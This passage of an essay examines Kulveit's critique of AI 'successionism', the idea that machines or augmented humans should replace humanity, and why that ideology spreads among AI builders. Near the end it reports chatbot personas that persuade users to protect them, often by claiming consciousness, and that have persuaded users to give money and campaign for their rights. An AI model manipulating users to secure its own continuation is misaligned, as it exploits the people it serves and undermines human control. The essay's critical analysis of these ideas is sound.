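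Sutton's phrase "digital intelligence or augmented humans" could be used in the same way, but an either-or statement can also be an honest admission of uncertainty. A doctor who doesn't know whether a patient has a viral or a bacterial infection can still tell him to rest and drink plenty of water, because that is good advice in both cases. If she prescribed antibiotics because he had one or the other, she would be acting as if she had diagnosed a bacterial infection.

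By this standard, some of Sutton's conclusions are sound. If either successor might come, people should prepare for both, and it makes sense to want the change to be voluntary in either case. But whether we should be proud, as he urges, depends on which successor arrives. We might be proud of augmented grandchildren and horrified by machines that had driven our grandchildren out. Sutton can remain uncertain about which will come, but that uncertainty doesn't justify recommending the same attitude to both.

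Critics can make the same mistake in reverse. Someone might condemn a plan to cure dementia with brain implants by describing a horrifying world of machines with no people. A critic who thinks Altman's or Kurzweil's hopes lead to that world has to show how. Calling either man pro-extinctionist presents that conclusion as if it were a description of what he hopes for.

Another participant in the discussion of *alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* argues that many versions of successionism are obviously bad, but that it would be illegitimate to rule out all of them now. One can accept this and still oppose every version that anyone is likely to build soon, which is nearly Kulveit's position. He allows that a wiser, more capable humanity might decide to hand over control after long reflection, but thinks this would be very different from losing control through competition.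 Leaving the question open for our descendants is a reason to avoid replacement now, since they have to exist in order to decide it.

### Why the idea spreads

Shifting between meanings may help successionism spread, because people who would reject the severe version can agree with the mild one. In a broader explanation, Kulveit treats ideas as competing for people's attention and suggests that an idea, true or not, can spread by relieving a conflict in the minds of those who adopt it.

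Most people who build AI have heard the argument that powerful AI could end in catastrophe, yet they are working to make it more powerful. Hardly anyone wants to see themselves as a villain. It is sad to think that machines may make human effort irrelevant, and frightening to think that they may kill everyone. People also want to be on the winning side of history, and they have grown up believing that technological progress is usually good. Kulveit argues that an ideology will appeal to people under these pressures if it makes them heroes, puts them on the right side of history and promises a good future. Successionism can do all of this by letting an engineer who feared that he was helping to end humanity believe that he is helping to bring about something greater.

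According to Kulveit, nobody has to invent successionism on purpose. People recombine existing ideas, and the combinations that relieve the most tension survive. Some of these ideas make humanity seem less worth saving by dwelling on its cruelty to animals and damage to the planet. Others raise the status of AI, for example by comparing a preference for humans to racism. Kulveit also traces the celebration of power and struggle to Italian Futurism, which had close ties to fascism.

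One of Kulveit's examples, the investor Marc Andreessen, fits badly. Andreessen is enthusiastic about technology, perhaps recklessly so, and his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* borrows from the Futurist Filippo Marinetti. But in the passage Kulveit quotes, Andreessen declares that people will always be "the masters of technology", so he denies that there will be a succession at all.

AI systems may now spread these ideas as well. Kulveit suggests that without moderation, the chatbot personas that do best are those that persuade users to protect them, often by claiming to be conscious. AI companies have the opposite incentive, so they train their assistants to seem harmless and content. Kulveit expects the result to be a gentler form of successionism, in which AIs talk about partnership and cosmic evolution and seldom mention replacement. If he is right, AI will mainly spread a version of successionism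 that is easier to defend.

Kulveit's account is a plausible hypothesis, but he presents no survey or experiment to support it. He predicts that the tension is greatest among people who work closest to advanced AI. That fits Teslo's impression, reported by Williams, that support for handover is even more common inside the AI companies than among safety researchers outside them. But people who already like the idea may be more likely to apply for jobs there. A better test would be to follow new employees for several years and see whether their views change.

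The engineer who told Teslo that he was resigned to a handover does not fit the pattern very well either. Resignation seems a strange belief to adopt for comfort, unless he was relieved to think that he couldn't have stopped the handover. The theory also explains the spread of successionism better than its origin. Moravec defended replacing people with machines in 1988, when no AI company was anywhere near superintelligence and he had much less to feel guilty about.

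Even if Kulveit is right about why people believe in succession, they could still be correct. A widow may believe in life after death because it consoles her, but her need for consolation is not evidence that death is the end. Beliefs on Kulveit's own side can be explained the same way. People might believe that AI will destroy the world because knowing a terrible secret makes them feel important, or because certain doom relieves them of responsibility. Neither motive is evidence of how dangerous AI is.

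For most of his essay, Kulveit sets aside whether successionism is true. He then gives separate reasons for thinking it false and dangerous. He argues that extinction would betray the ancestors who struggled to get us here, but our ancestors wanted many things we rightly reject, such as the persecution of heretics. His argument about legitimacy is much stronger. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so anyone who wanted to replace humanity soon would have to force or trick them. He also warns against mistaking persuasiveness for moral wisdom, since chatbots have already persuaded some users to give them money and campaign for their rights.

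His account of how the idea spreads is most useful as advice to people who are attracted to it. An engineer whose philosophy makes him a hero and requires him to keep his well-paid job has good reason to check the argument again. The engineer could start by writing down which successor he means and what he expects to happen to his neighbours.
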